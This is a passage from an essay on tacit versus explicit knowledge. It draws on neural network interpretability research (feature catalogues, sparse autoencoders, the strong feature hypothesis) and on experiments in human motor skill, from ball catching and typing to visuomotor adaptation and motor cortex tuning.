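| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The descriptions of A and B are true of both networks, which differ only in one weight. Someone who knew only these descriptions could not tell whether the network was running a staircase light or a doorbell.

Describing the output unit as well would show that the network now behaves differently, but not what changed inside it. The unit's description changes from "exactly one input is on" to "at least one input is on". But the descriptions of all three units can stay the same while the mechanism changes. If B's weight is 1 instead of 0, the output turns on when A + B is at least 1, so the network still computes "or" and every unit responds to the same inputs as before. Now suppose that both inputs are on and an experimenter silences A. The output turns off if B's weight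 is 0, but stays on if it is 1, because B is then enough to drive it.

Three complete and correct stimulus descriptions therefore fit two different mechanisms. The descriptions predict everything the undamaged network will do, but not what it will do after damage.

We also can't fully understand a network from its weights alone. One commenter on Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay about methods for studying networks, considers a classifier that distinguishes A from B. However much we know about its weights, we can't tell whether it is safe until we know what A and B are. We can tell from the weights 1 and −1 that the little network checks for exactly one of two things, but we need to know the stimuli to learn that those things are light switches.

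### Three ways to fall short

People who say that stimulus descriptions cannot capture tacit knowledge may mean that no description of it in terms of stimuli exists. This is true of weights but false of the activations of a network without randomness, provided that the description can include past inputs and the starting state.

They may instead mean that no description is short enough for a person to use, or that no familiar word fits. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, illustrate this with games. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but someone who follows three rules will never lose. Lillicrap and Kording knew of no similarly short way to judge a position in the board game Go, and they expected a network that plays Go well to be about as complicated as the game. They added an example from ordinary knowledge. People know that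 balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, but no one could work this out from a simple principle.

Lillicrap and Kording may be right that many networks have no short description. But their argument applies to descriptions of any kind, including descriptions of weights. It also applies to explicit knowledge, since an encyclopedia states its facts explicitly and is still very long. So it gives no reason to attribute the lack of a short description to stimulus descriptions or tacit knowledge in particular.

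Even when a short description exists, people may be unlikely to find it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses homomorphic encryption, a way to compute with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, as an extreme case. A toy version that handles only multiplication encrypts a number by cubing it, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder. It turns 2 into 8 and 3 into 27. A machine then multiplies 8 by 27 to get 216, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 18. The machine never stores 2, 3 or 6, but 18 is the encrypted form of 6. Someone who knows the scheme can describe the machine's states briefly, but the states of a realistic version would look meaningless to anyone who doesn't.

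Trained networks are not normally this obscure, but researchers can still overlook part of what they compute. Lampinen and colleagues describe a network that learned to report two properties of its input, an easy one that a weighted sum can detect and a much harder one. It reported both perfectly on new examples. Just before the output, the easy property accounted for over half the variation in activity, and the hard one for only about 5%. Someone who described the units by what they mainly responded to could miss half of what the network computed. The hard property still has a stimulus description, and a researcher who already knew about it could look for it. For this reason, Lampinen and colleagues still consider the study of representations useful, but they doubt it will easily lead to complete understanding.

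Finally, a description can be available and short but fail to explain what the system does, as with the descriptions of A and B. Researchers often grade descriptions of features by how well they match a network's activations. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that such grades do not separate trained language models from ones with random weights. A good grade is therefore weak evidence that a description captures something the network has learned.

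*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from Apollo Research, gives a reason to expect this. A method that looks only at activations may find "features of the activations", which are patterns in the data that the network does not use. A commenter on the essay offers an example in which all the inputs to a layer lie along a complicated curve, and the layer rotates the plane that contains it. The method could divide the curve into pieces and treat each as a feature, although the layer would rotate any other points in the plane the same way. Another commenter replied that researchers can check a feature by changing it and watching the output. Apollo Research had a good answer, which was that if researchers must study what the network does with its activations to find its features, they need more than the activations.

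A system with tacit knowledge can still be described, but a description in terms of stimuli can miss that knowledge. Martin Davies's common-cause condition for tacit knowledge, which *What Do Large Language Models Know?* recommends for language models, is about causes inside the system, and a list of the stimuli that each unit responds to would not reveal them.

### Lewis Smith and the strong feature hypothesis

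In his 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith, who studies language models at Google DeepMind, used Dennett's idea to argue against the hope of a complete catalogue of features. He accepts that networks represent many things as directions in their activations. He questions the stronger hypothesis that a network's whole computation consists of operations on such directions, and that people can understand what each direction stands for on its own. If that hypothesis were true, a large enough catalogue would describe the network completely.

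Smith doubted that many researchers would defend this openly, but thought their methods often assumed it. Language models can state many facts for which nobody has found a feature, even with a sparse autoencoder of 34 million directions. Some researchers concluded that there might be orders of magnitude more features to find. Their conclusion assumes that a network needs a feature for everything it knows. Smith suggested that a network might make legal knight moves through various circuits and rough rules, without a feature for how knights move. The regress argument does not settle whether knowledge of knight moves works this way.

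A longer catalogue might even be less informative. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes. A large sparse autoencoder might use nine directions, one for each combination, and the catalogue would not show that the network treats colour and shape separately. An even larger one could use one direction for each example, which would make the catalogue little better than the list with 10²³⁶ lines.

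Another of Smith's examples is the counter in a program that repeats an operation. When Dennett's calculator computes 6 × 7 by adding sevens, it might count the additions, so that the counter stands at 4 when the running total is 28. This 4 is not a property of the 6, the 7 or the answer, 42. We could define it by listing the problems and moments at which the counter reaches 4, but it would be much more helpful to say that it is the value of a counter. The example is a good objection to the idea that every direction must stand for a simple property of the input. But it is not an example of tacit knowledge, because the counter is a distinct state that the program reads to determine when to stop.

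Smith also asked whether "with an Arabic feature" is a good answer to the question of how a network recognises Arabic. The feature might respond to Arabic letters or to Arabic grammar. More careful descriptions of the stimuli could distinguish these possibilities. A letter detector would also respond to Persian, which uses mostly the same letters, but a feature that depended on Arabic grammar might not. Even if we found that the feature depended on grammar, we would not know how the network checks the grammar.

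The most striking example in the essay is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it chooses one move over another because the search found better positions after the first. Smith argued that the reasons for the choice might not be represented anywhere except at the level of the whole system. This seems too strong, because the search keeps records of the moves it has tried and how promising they looked, and a programmer can read them. The procedure that builds and compares these records is a better candidate for something tacit. The records are explicit, but they are still awkward to describe in terms of stimuli because they concern positions that are not on the board and may never be, like the soaking that Fodor's hiker wants to avoid. Smith acknowledged that language models have no built-in search of this kind, and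 would have been fairly surprised to find one in their weights.

An observation from Smith's own work may be more relevant to language models. In small models, certain features seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural when the model processed relative clauses. But in the text that activated them most strongly, many of these features seemed to have a more specific role. Smith took this to mean that what a feature stands for depends on how the network uses it, and can differ between contexts. The observation was informal, but if it holds up, a catalogue that gives each feature one fixed meaning would be wrong about some features.

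Commenters on the essay doubted that anyone could test the hypothesis. One pointed out that existing methods could not distinguish a network that does not work through features from one whose features people cannot interpret. Smith replied that a mechanism would count against the hypothesis if it had a clear job but nobody could break it down into operations on directions. Another commenter suggested that the hidden layers of ordinary language models were already such mechanisms, because they apply non-linear functions. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward reading, but noted that *Toy Models of Superposition* had encouraged people to treat these layers as approximate operations on directions, and the rest as noise. The exchange suggests that the hypothesis is testable only if its defenders say in advance what counts as a feature, because otherwise they can widen the definition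 whenever they meet an exception.

Another commenter wondered whether a mathematical measure of how hard a task is to learn could define tacit representation. Smith objected that this would measure a property of the task, while whether a representation is tacit depends on how a system does the task. A program could rank chess moves using an explicit rule, a search or a network, and the task would be the same.

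In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong", and that the regress of understanding had probably always been fatal to the version in which each direction has a simple meaning. The regress is a convincing objection to the view that the catalogue of features alone explains understanding, but less so once the connections between features are included, since these could explain what the features cannot. Smith found it more defensible to say that networks mainly operate on directions, which people may not be able to interpret, but was sceptical of this too. According to the review, the strong hypothesis had become much less common among researchers, though they still found sparse autoencoders useful for exploration.

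### Naming outputs and internal variables

Defenders of catalogues can reply that a description need not mention only stimuli. Elhage and colleagues already counted as features some units that help a language model produce certain words, and we naturally describe such units by what they do. A neuron that helps turn the rider's handlebars might likewise be easier to describe by that effect than by the combinations of sights and sensations that activate it.

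A description can also name other internal states. In the staircase network, the output turns on when A is on and B is off. In the doorbell network, if B's weight is 0, the output turns on when A is on; if B's weight is 1, it turns on when A or B is on. Because these descriptions state the effects of the weights, they distinguish all three mechanisms and correctly predict what happens when an experimenter silences A.

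This reply is a good defense of describing networks by their features, but it implies that naming stimuli is not enough. It also implies that know-how can appear in a description of a system without having its own state in the system. For example, the description of the staircase network includes the fact that B prevents the output from turning on, although no unit stands for that fact.

The connections in large networks are hard to describe. Researchers at Anthropic have drawn "attribution graphs", which trace how features affect each other and the output for one input. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, say that interference weights are a central problem in going from such single cases to the whole model. These weights make some features appear connected only because their directions overlap, which happens when many features share the same units.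 A researcher who listed all the connections would have to work out which ones the network actually uses.

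## What skilled movement shows about tacit knowledge

Cyclists can't state the rule they steer by, but their brains might still contain it. Philosophers often start from cases like this when they debate whether skill depends on facts that the performer represents. Researchers have since run experiments on catching, typing and reaching to measure how much people's descriptions of their movements differ from what they do.

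### A rule that riders follow without knowing it

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy, made the phrase "tacit knowledge" well known. In his 1958 book *Personal Knowledge*, he worked out how cyclists stay upright. A rider who starts to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right. The bicycle then follows a curve to the right, which pushes the rider back to the left. For a given lean, the curve should be gentler at higher speeds. In a steady turn its radius is

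r = v² / (g tan θ)

where v is the speed, θ is the angle of lean and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. At a lean of 5°, a rider going 4 metres per second needs a circle with a radius of about 19 metres. At 8 metres per second the radius is about 75 metres.

Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and Polanyi pointed out that it would not help a learner, who can't work out a curve while falling. So riders do not consciously apply the rule. An unconscious process might apply it, but the example can be explained without that. A rider who simply turns towards the fall until the bicycle comes upright will make gentler curves at higher speeds, because a slight turn is then enough. Most bicycles, if pushed hard enough without a rider, also steer into their falls and stay up for some distance, so some of what looks like the rider's know-how comes from the bicycle.

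### Rules as training wheels

Hubert Dreyfus went further than Polanyi, claiming that learning and skilled action need no representations in the mind or the brain. He made this claim in a 2002 paper that shares its title with Brooks's, *Intelligence without Representation*, where he described five stages by which an adult becomes an expert. A student driver starts with rules, such as shifting to second gear at ten miles an hour, and then learns to go by the sound of the engine. A competent driver leaving the freeway works out whether the car is going too fast. A proficient driver sees at once that the car is going too fast but still has to decide how to slow down, while an expert eases off the accelerator without having to decide.

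Dreyfus thought that experts have learned to distinguish a huge number of situations and to respond to each in its own way. He cited an estimate that a chess master can tell apart roughly 50,000 types of positions. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (Stanley and Krakauer, 2013) quotes a passage in which he compared rules to training wheels. He saw no more reason to think that a beginner's rules become unconscious than to think that a child who has learned to ride without training wheels still has invisible ones.

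Dreyfus's evidence came mainly from what skilled action feels like. An expert tennis player feels the arm go up and the racket reach its angle, but could not describe that angle. This is weak evidence about the player's brain, which might calculate the angle without the player feeling anything. His claims about the brain relied on artificial networks, in which training changes the weights without storing separate memories, and on a theory by the neuroscientist Walter Freeman. In Freeman's theory, learning shapes a landscape of possible brain states, and the brain's activity moves through it like a ball rolling into a valley. The player moves in whatever way brings the activity closer to the bottom of the valley, and nothing has to represent the bottom in advance.

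Dreyfus conceded that such a valley is a representation "only in the very weak sense" that it incorporates past experience and leads to action. This is close to what Dennett called tacit representation, so the two philosophers may disagree here mostly about a word. Dreyfus's stronger claim, that skill needs no representations at all, doesn't follow from Freeman's theory. The ball's position in the landscape changes during the swing and controls the movement, so it could well represent how far the racket still has to go.

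### Know-how as knowledge of facts

The philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended an opposing view in their 2001 paper "Knowing How", that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing a fact about some way of riding, namely that it is a way for you to ride. One argument for this kind of view comes from grammar. A tennis player knows where to stand, when to swing and how to swing. Knowing where and when is clearly knowledge of facts, and it would be odd if "know" meant something else before "how".

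Someone can watch a cyclist, learn that this is a way to ride, and still fall off. To meet this objection, Stanley and Williamson required the rider to think of the way of riding "practically", as someone does when riding. Their theory depends heavily on this requirement, and a critic may suspect that it brings back the ability the theory was supposed to explain.

The view need not conflict with Dennett's. Stanley and Krakauer approve of the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's remark that to know a fact is to have information and be able to use it to guide action. A symbol in the brain could provide this information, and perhaps the strengths of many connections could too. If so, the rider could know a fact about steering that is not explicitly represented in the rider's brain. Whether know-how is knowledge of facts is a separate question from whether it is explicitly represented, and an argument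 about the meaning of "know" can only help answer the first.

Stanley and Krakauer also reject the idea that people who know a fact must be able to say it. They borrow Fodor's point that dogs and small children know how to do many things they can't explain. They also question what "able to say" means. A punch-drunk boxer may be unable to describe how to fight a left-handed opponent, but he can throw some punches and say "this is how you do it". If that counts as saying it, nearly every skill can be put into words, but if it doesn't, some ordinary facts can't be put into words either, such as the fact that this object, whatever it is, is partly hidden.

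### Knowing what to do and doing it well

Stanley and Krakauer split skill into two parts. The first is knowledge of what to do, such as which shot to play and how to start it. The second is "motor acuity", which makes a chosen movement smoother and less variable. Motor acuity improves with practice, but they don't consider it knowledge. They compare it with the ability to see small differences in the angle of a line.

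Stanley and Krakauer include knowledge in skill mainly because skilled people control when and how they use their skills. As Aristotle observed, an expert can make mistakes on purpose. Ryle's example was a clown who deliberately trips as clumsy people do, after rehearsal and at the right moment. Someone with only acuity could not do this. *Knowledge of facts mediate "continuous improvement" in elite sport* (Toner, 2014) supports Stanley and Krakauer with the case of elite athletes. *Knowledge and skill* (Van Dijk and Bongers, 2013) objects that they make skill depend on knowledge only by first treating the two as different kinds of thing. *The Role of Information in Knowledge-How* (Najenson and Fresco, 2021) argues that both sides of the wider debate still have to explain what practice contributes and how information-carrying states relate to variation in movement.

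The most famous evidence against a role for knowledge in motor skill comes from H.M., a patient who forgot new events soon after they happened, following an operation on both temporal lobes for severe epilepsy. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star with a pencil while he could see his work only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although he neither remembered having done the task before nor found it familiar. Neuroscientists concluded that people can learn a motor skill without retaining any facts about it.

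Stanley and Krakauer reply that H.M. received spoken instructions every time, and used them. In a later experiment they describe, Shumita Roy and Norman Park gave amnesic patients unfamiliar tools that nobody could work out how to use just by looking. The patients' movements improved from day to day, but only because someone told them again each day what the tool was and how to use it. Their improvement therefore fell short of skill, which also requires remembering such facts.

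This reply is more convincing for the tools than for the star. Any participant has to be told what the experimenter wants, but "trace the star" does not explain how to move a pencil when the mirror reverses it. H.M. apparently did retain something useful about that, but the experiment doesn't show in what form. His brain may have stored a record that movements towards and away from the body are reversed, which his motor system could use but he could not consciously recall. Or practice may have altered the connections that turn what he saw into movements. H.M.'s case shows that someone can benefit from practice without remembering it, but not whether what he learned was represented explicitly or tacitly.

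### What catchers don't know about their eyes

Catching a ball is a better test case than cycling because researchers have a good theory of which signal people use, and people should be able to report that signal. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, studied balls thrown straight towards the catcher. The signal is α, the angle of the catcher's gaze above the horizontal when following the ball.

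Many people assume that α goes up and then down, because the ball does. That is wrong for a ball that is about to hit them in the eye. Suppose the ball starts at eye level, approaches at a horizontal speed v and takes a time T to arrive. If we ignore air resistance, at time t it is ½gt(T − t) above eye level and v(T − t) away. So

tan α = ½gt(T − t) / [v(T − t)] = gt / (2v)

The T − t cancels, so tan α grows at a constant rate until the ball arrives. The angle α also grows, but more and more slowly. For a ball thrown from 8 metres away at 45°, α is about 27° when the ball is at its highest and 45° when it arrives.

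If the ball is going to land in front of the catcher, the angle α eventually starts to fall. If the ball is going overhead, α rises faster and faster. Catchers can therefore reach the ball by running so that α keeps rising, but more and more slowly. Someone running forward speeds up if α starts to fall, and slows down if its rise accelerates. Reed and colleagues report that this theory explains 99% of the variation in data from people running to catch.

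In their first experiment, they asked 18 people who thought they were better than average at ball games how they would know where to go to catch a ball thrown from 20 metres away. Only one, a physics graduate student, mentioned the angle of gaze. The student had worked it out on the spot and was wrong about how it is used. Some participants said "experience". The others said they looked at where the ball reached its highest point, but the angle of gaze rises smoothly through that point, so a catcher can't see when the ball gets there.

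Next, Reed and colleagues explained the angle of gaze to 24 students and asked how it would change during five kinds of throw. The students scored only 28% on the ball they would catch in front of the eye, but as high as 98% on other throws. They were equally confident about all five. Those who played ball games at a high level did no better than the rest.

In the last experiment, nine students each tried to catch 20 balls while paying attention to their gaze, then chose from seven descriptions of what it had done. Film of each student's catch closest to eye level showed the gaze angle α rising throughout. One student chose the correct description, "up at a decreasing rate". Six said that their gaze had gone up and then stayed constant, and the other two said that it had dropped dramatically at the last moment. The group is small, and the six were not far off, since the angle was rising slowly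 by then. Reed and colleagues reply that people can use such slow changes to control their running, so their visual systems must detect them.

Reed and colleagues assume that the catcher's rule, to keep the angle rising at a decreasing rate, lies in the strengths of neural connections and not in an inner sentence. They cite an artificial network that received the changing angle as input and produced a forward or backward acceleration. Its designers started with many variants, kept the ones that got closest to the ball and combined their structures to make new ones. After about 50 rounds, the network reliably reached the ball, using the same strategy as people. This shows that wiring is enough for the skill, but it doesn't rule out that people also have a stored rule.

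The experiments suggest that the catcher's brain represents the signal explicitly, or nearly so, in Dennett's sense. Some state in the brain has to change as α changes and control the legs accordingly, or the catcher couldn't correct a run halfway through. Yet catchers confidently misdescribe what this state stands for. (The brain may use some other quantity that varies with α, but the same reasoning would apply.) So catching is a counterexample to the inference that if people can't describe something, nothing in their brain explicitly represents it. The rule for using the signal may still be tacit, but none of the three experiments tested this.

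### What typists don't know about their keyboards

Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013), in *What skilled typists don't know about the QWERTY keyboard*, found a similar gap in another everyday skill. They asked skilled typists to fill in the letters on a picture of a blank keyboard, and the typists put 57% of them in the right place. The typists were right 79% of the time when asked about one key at a time, and 94% of the time in normal typing. Random guesses would put about 4% of the letters in the right place, so the typists could report much of the layout, but not all of it.

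Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to 'let your fingers do the walking'* (2013) reports that novice typists don't seem to learn where the keys are in the first place. This fits poorly with Dreyfus's account of how instruction turns into skill, in which drivers learn rules and later drop them, although he did say that people acquire many skills by trial and error. It fits equally poorly with the view that a skill is a set of instructions that has become unconscious.

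Typists can recover some of the missing knowledge by typing. In *Do you know where your fingers have been* (2010), skilled typists judged the direction from one key to another. Those who had to imagine the keyboard were slower and made larger errors than those who could look at it or who first typed the two letters. The brain therefore has the information in a form that the fingers can use, and people can learn about it by observing what their fingers do.

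The brain might still contain a map of the keyboard that is available only to the system that moves the fingers. But typing doesn't require a map. The brain could have a separate link from each letter to a finger movement, in which case the location of a key relative to the others would be tacit. We can't distinguish these possibilities by asking typists to fill in a blank keyboard, but we could with Martin Davies's test for revision. Suppose someone shifted the whole keyboard one key to the left, and a typist practised with only a few letters. If the typist could then find the other letters too, a single state probably underlies all the movements. If every letter needed its own practice, there are probably separate links.

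### An unreported correction that spoils a good strategy

Experiments with a rotated cursor let researchers observe stated and unstated knowledge operating together. Participants reach for a target on a screen without seeing their hand. A cursor shows the hand's path rotated, for example by 45° anticlockwise, so participants have to reach 45° clockwise of the target to hit it.

In 2014, the psychologists Jordan Taylor, John Krakauer and Richard Ivry asked participants to report before each reach where they were going to aim. Chen and Taylor, in *Revisiting the explicit-implicit additivity assumption in visuomotor adaptation*, explain how this divides what people have learned into two parts. If A is how far the hand has turned in total and E is the aim that the person reports, the implicit part is

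I = A − E

If a participant reports aiming 30° clockwise and the hand goes 42° clockwise, the participant did not intend the other 12° of the correction. In this field, "explicit" means that people can report the strategy and "implicit" means that they can't, so neither term has Dennett's meaning.

The implicit part can work against the strategy. *Understanding implicit and explicit sensorimotor learning through neural dynamics* describes a 2006 experiment in which Pietro Mazzoni and Krakauer told participants exactly how the cursor was rotated and had them aim 45° clockwise to compensate. This worked almost perfectly at first, but then the participants' reaches drifted further and further past the target. Reaches in a control group that used no strategy drifted by as much over the experiment, but in that group the drift improved performance.

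The usual explanation is that the brain contains a forward model, which predicts what a movement will look and feel like. *Cerebellum, Predictions and Errors* connects such models with the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. When a participant aims 45° clockwise of the target, the model predicts that the cursor will go there, but it lands on the target. The participant wanted this result, but the implicit process treats the 45° difference as an error and shifts the next reach a little further clockwise. Once this shift has reached 10°, the hand goes 55° clockwise and the cursor misses the target by 10°.

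Other experiments confirm that people make this correction without intending to. In *Interference Underlies Attenuation upon Relearning in Sensorimotor Adaptation*, the cursor always moved at a fixed angle to the target, such as 15°, whatever the hand did. The experimenters told participants to ignore the cursor, but their reaches still drifted away from the target. Practice doesn't make the whole correction implicit, however. In *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, Wilterson and Taylor (2021) trained people for five days in a row, and the implicit part still levelled off.

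### Whether the two parts add up

Subtracting the reported aim from total adaptation measures the implicit part properly only if the two parts add up to the total. 't Hart, Taqvi and colleagues (2024), in *Measures of Implicit and Explicit Adaptation Do Not Linearly Add*, measured all three separately. Their main group of 24 people faced a 30° rotation. They reported their aims, and on some trials they reached without a cursor or any strategy, which should leave only the implicit part. On average, they aimed 3.7° away from the target, and the implicit part was 11.2°. These add up to 14.9°, but total adaptation was 26.0°.

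't Hart and colleagues used a different test. If the parts add up, someone whose strategy is 1° larger should have an implicit part that is 1° smaller, so a graph of the implicit part against the strategy should have a slope of −1. They found a slope of about −0.2. They also reanalysed earlier data from 24 groups with separate measures of both parts, and none had a slope consistent with −1.

Liddy (2026), in *Mistaking Covariance for Combination in Sensorimotor Adaptation*, objects that the slope compares different people, while the question is whether the parts add up within each person. Imagine three people who face a rotation of 30°, and whose implicit process corrects 60% of whatever their strategy leaves over:

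| Strategy | Implicit part | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 15° | 20° |
| 10° | 12° | 22° |
| 15° | 9° | 24° |

The parts add up exactly in every row. But each extra degree of strategy reduces the implicit part by only 0.6°, so the slope is −0.6. A slope of −1 would require everyone to reach the same total, or at least the total to be unrelated to the size of the strategy. If the implicit part comes from subtraction, the expected slope is

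β = ρ(σ_A / σ_E) − 1

where ρ is the correlation between total and strategy across people, and the σs measure how much each of them varies. Liddy also simulated 1,000 people whose parts added up perfectly, with realistic measurement errors, and got a slope of −0.35.

Chen and Taylor tested this more directly in 58 people, using a 45° rotation. For each person, they subtracted the implicit and explicit parts from total adaptation, A − (I + E). The result should average zero if the parts add up to the total. They also allowed for two ways in which experimenters might underestimate the implicit part. It is strongest near the direction in which people have been aiming, so a test at the target misses some of it, and some of it fades within a minute. The parts still did not add up. People with larger strategies did have smaller implicit parts, so the two at least trade off. Chen and Taylor suggest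 that the mismatch could come from imprecise measurements, a further process that nobody has measured, or a more complicated interaction.

Liddy agrees with this kind of test in principle but thinks it is hard to carry out, because researchers can't measure all three quantities at the same moment. *Perceptual prediction error supports implicit process in motor learning* also warns that asking people where they are aiming may change what they learn. It is still unclear whether the parts add up, and until researchers know, they should be cautious about estimating the size of the unreported part. It clearly exists, though, because the drift that spoiled a correct strategy was visible without subtracting anything.

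### An unreported process that depends on beliefs

Subtraction also lumps together everything people don't report. In *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026) found two processes in this remainder. One is the automatic correction that spoiled Mazzoni and Krakauer's strategy, which they call implicit recalibration. The other, "implicit aiming", helps choose which movement to make.

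To isolate implicit aiming, Wang and colleagues waited 1.5 seconds after each reach before showing the cursor, a delay that almost eliminates recalibration. They increased the cursor's rotation by half a degree per trial up to 70°, and later reduced it to 25°. At three points they told their 19 participants to reach straight for the target, but the reaches were still off by 10° to 14°. They argue that the participants weren't just failing to drop a conscious strategy, because the same people had earlier dropped a strategy for a sudden 70° rotation within a single trial.

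Wang and colleagues then changed what people believed by telling one new group in detail how the rotation would grow, and another only that people's movements tend to become biased when they repeat them without seeing their hand. Both groups went through the same rotation. Compared with the first experiment, the unintended deviation was 6.4° smaller in the group that knew about the rotation and 9.2° larger in the group that expected a bias. Wang and colleagues infer that participants unknowingly attributed part of the error to the cursor and part to their own bodies, and kept correcting for the bodily part after they stopped correcting for the cursor.

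Implicit aiming probably works on representations by Pylyshyn's test, because it changes sensibly with people's beliefs, even though people don't notice it. Recalibration doesn't respond to instructions in this way, but that doesn't show that it works without representations, as with visual illusions.

The two processes also differed when people encountered the same rotation again. People relearned it faster when the experiment isolated implicit aiming, and more slowly when it isolated recalibration. Wang and colleagues matched each result with a different computer model. In the model for implicit aiming, the brain keeps a separate memory for each situation and estimates which situation it is in. When the rotation returns, the brain recognises it and retrieves the right memory. In the model for recalibration, learning shifts the balance between groups of neurons in the cerebellum that are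 tuned to opposite directions. Nothing in this model stands for the situation, and activity left over from unlearning the rotation slows relearning.

Of these findings, this one bears most directly on explicit and tacit representation. People aren't aware of either process, but one model explains its data using an internal state for the situation, and the other doesn't need one. The evidence isn't conclusive. A model without such a state might also relearn faster, for instance if the first encounter made it more sensitive to errors. Wang and colleagues also could not run the model for implicit aiming on the recalibration experiments, because that model needs a cursor that responds to the hand.

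### Models of the body that nobody can describe

People can't describe their forward models, but many researchers regard these models as representations. A forward model's prediction is plausibly an explicit representation. It changes with each movement, the brain compares it with visual feedback, and it can be wrong, as it was when the participants expected to see the cursor 45° from the target. The prediction is a distinct state with a function, like the signal that cancels a fruit fly's expected view of its own turn.

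It is harder to say how the brain stores what the model has learned. It could store the rotation as a single number, m, and add it to the direction of every movement to predict where the cursor will go:

predicted direction = direction of the hand + m

The brain could store an estimate of the rotation, m, and adjust it after each reach by a fraction of the error. Other processes could read m, and it would explicitly represent the rotation, even though nobody could report it. Alternatively, the brain could change many connections, each of which matters only for movements in certain directions. The model would make the same predictions for practised movements, but no state would stand for the rotation.

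These possibilities predict different effects on movements in other directions. According to Chen and Taylor, practice in one direction affects some directions more than others, which shouldn't happen if the brain used a single number everywhere. In an earlier experiment they describe, people kept reaching about 13° off course near the direction in which they had been aiming, but only about 10° off course at the target, roughly 26° away. The effect forms a bell-shaped curve around the aim. This suggests that practice changes how the brain handles movements similar to the ones practised. By Davies's condition, no single state would then explain the corrections in all directions.

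But a brain could also store the rotation as a number and apply it less confidently to unfamiliar movements, which would produce a similar curve. Behaviour alone may not distinguish these explanations. Recordings from the neurons that control movement offer another way to look for the missing state.

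## How far stimuli and movements account for neural activity

The motor cortex is the part of the brain's surface that sends commands towards the muscles. Researchers first studied it much as they had studied vision, but they looked for the properties of movements, rather than stimuli, that made each neuron fire most. Even if these properties fully explained the neurons' activity, tacit know-how could still lie in the connections between neurons. Any activity they don't explain is still worth examining, because it could go unexplained for several reasons.

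### Neurons tuned to a direction

Georgopoulos, Kalaska and colleagues (1982), in *On the relations between the direction of two-dimensional arm movements*, recorded from four monkeys that moved a handle from the centre of a board to one of eight lights around it. Of the 323 neurons that were active in this task, 241 fired at rates that varied in an orderly way with the direction of movement. For about three quarters of those, the tuning curve was a cosine:

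r = b + k cos(θ − θ₀)

Here r is the firing rate, θ is the direction of movement and θ₀ is the neuron's preferred direction. The constant b is the neuron's average rate over all directions, and k is how far the rate rises above b in the preferred direction.

Suppose b is 20 spikes per second, k is 10 and the neuron prefers 90°, straight up. It fires at 30 spikes per second for an upward movement and 10 for a downward one. It fires at 25 for movements at both 30° and 150°, so its rate alone does not determine the direction.

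Georgopoulos later dealt with this by combining many neurons into a "population vector". Each neuron contributes an arrow along its preferred direction with a length of r − b, and the arrow points the other way if r − b is negative. For a movement at 30° and four neurons with the same b and k, the arrows are:

| Preferred direction | r | r − b | Rightward part | Upward part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
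| 0° (right) | 28.66 | 8.66 | 8.66 | 0 |
| 90° (up) | 25 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 180° (left) | 11.34 | −8.66 | 8.66 | 0 |
| 270° (down) | 15 | −5 | 0 | 5 |

The arrows add up to 17.32 to the right and 10 upward, which is an arrow at 30°. With 224 real neurons and movements in three dimensions, the sum pointed very close to where the monkey's arm went, and it did so before the arm started to move.

The direction of a reach is therefore linearly decodable, or explicit in the neuroscientists' sense. This is useful to engineers, and *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* still describes cosine tuning as a standard model in its field. But the researcher adds up the arrows, and the result does not show that anything in the monkey does so, or that the neurons' function is to represent direction. *From the motor cortex to the movement and back again*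 presents a model in which the tuning comes from the geometry of the arm. How much each muscle stretches or shortens depends on the direction of the reach, so neurons whose activity is related to muscles would appear tuned to direction.

### Fetz's doubt

The physiologist Eberhard Fetz questioned the whole search for such neurons in 1992. In *Are movement parameters recognizably coded in the activity of single neurons?* (1992, reprinted 1994), he objected that researchers typically pick out the neurons with a recognisable relation to the task and ignore the others. The 1982 experiment gives an idea of the numbers. Georgopoulos and colleagues found 606 neurons related to arm movements, so the 180 or so with cosine tuning were about 30% of them. (In fairness, nearly half of the 606 were silent during the task and fired only during other movements, such as raising the arm.)

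Fetz also looked at neurons that demonstrably influence a particular muscle. Even these neurons fired in widely varied patterns relative to the force the muscle produced. In *Saving the baby*, his reply to commentators, he added that the more situations experimenters test, the fewer neurons keep a consistent relation to any one property of movement. A neuron that seems to stand for direction may stop doing so when the monkey has to push against a load or reach in a different part of space.

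Fetz thought a neuron with an odd firing pattern might make sense only when considered together with other neurons. If a muscle needs a total input of 20 and then 40, one neuron could fire at 14 and then 16, and another at 6 and then 24. Their total doubles as required, although the first neuron's rate rises only slightly and the second's quadruples. Researchers can trace the connections in an artificial network and see its units combining in this way, so Fetz recommended simulating networks as well as recording from neurons.

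His doubt was narrower than some of his critics assumed. He accepted that neurons further from the muscles could code movement properties very well, and that some neurons track a steady force better than the muscle's own units do. He also considered the coding of stimuli by sensory neurons more secure. His findings are not evidence of tacit knowledge, because some of the neurons may depend on variables the experimenters left out, such as load or posture, and others on combinations that have no convenient name.

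### Activity that sets its own course

A more radical alternative is that activity in the motor cortex mostly follows from the activity just before it. According to the Simons Foundation (2020), this idea also appeared in print as early as 1992, but testing it required recordings from many neurons. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, set out the two views as equations. On the older view, each neuron's rate is a function of movement properties:

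rₙ(t) = fₙ(direction, speed, target position, …)

On the newer one, the rates of all the neurons together, r, determine how they will change:

dr/dt = f(r) + u

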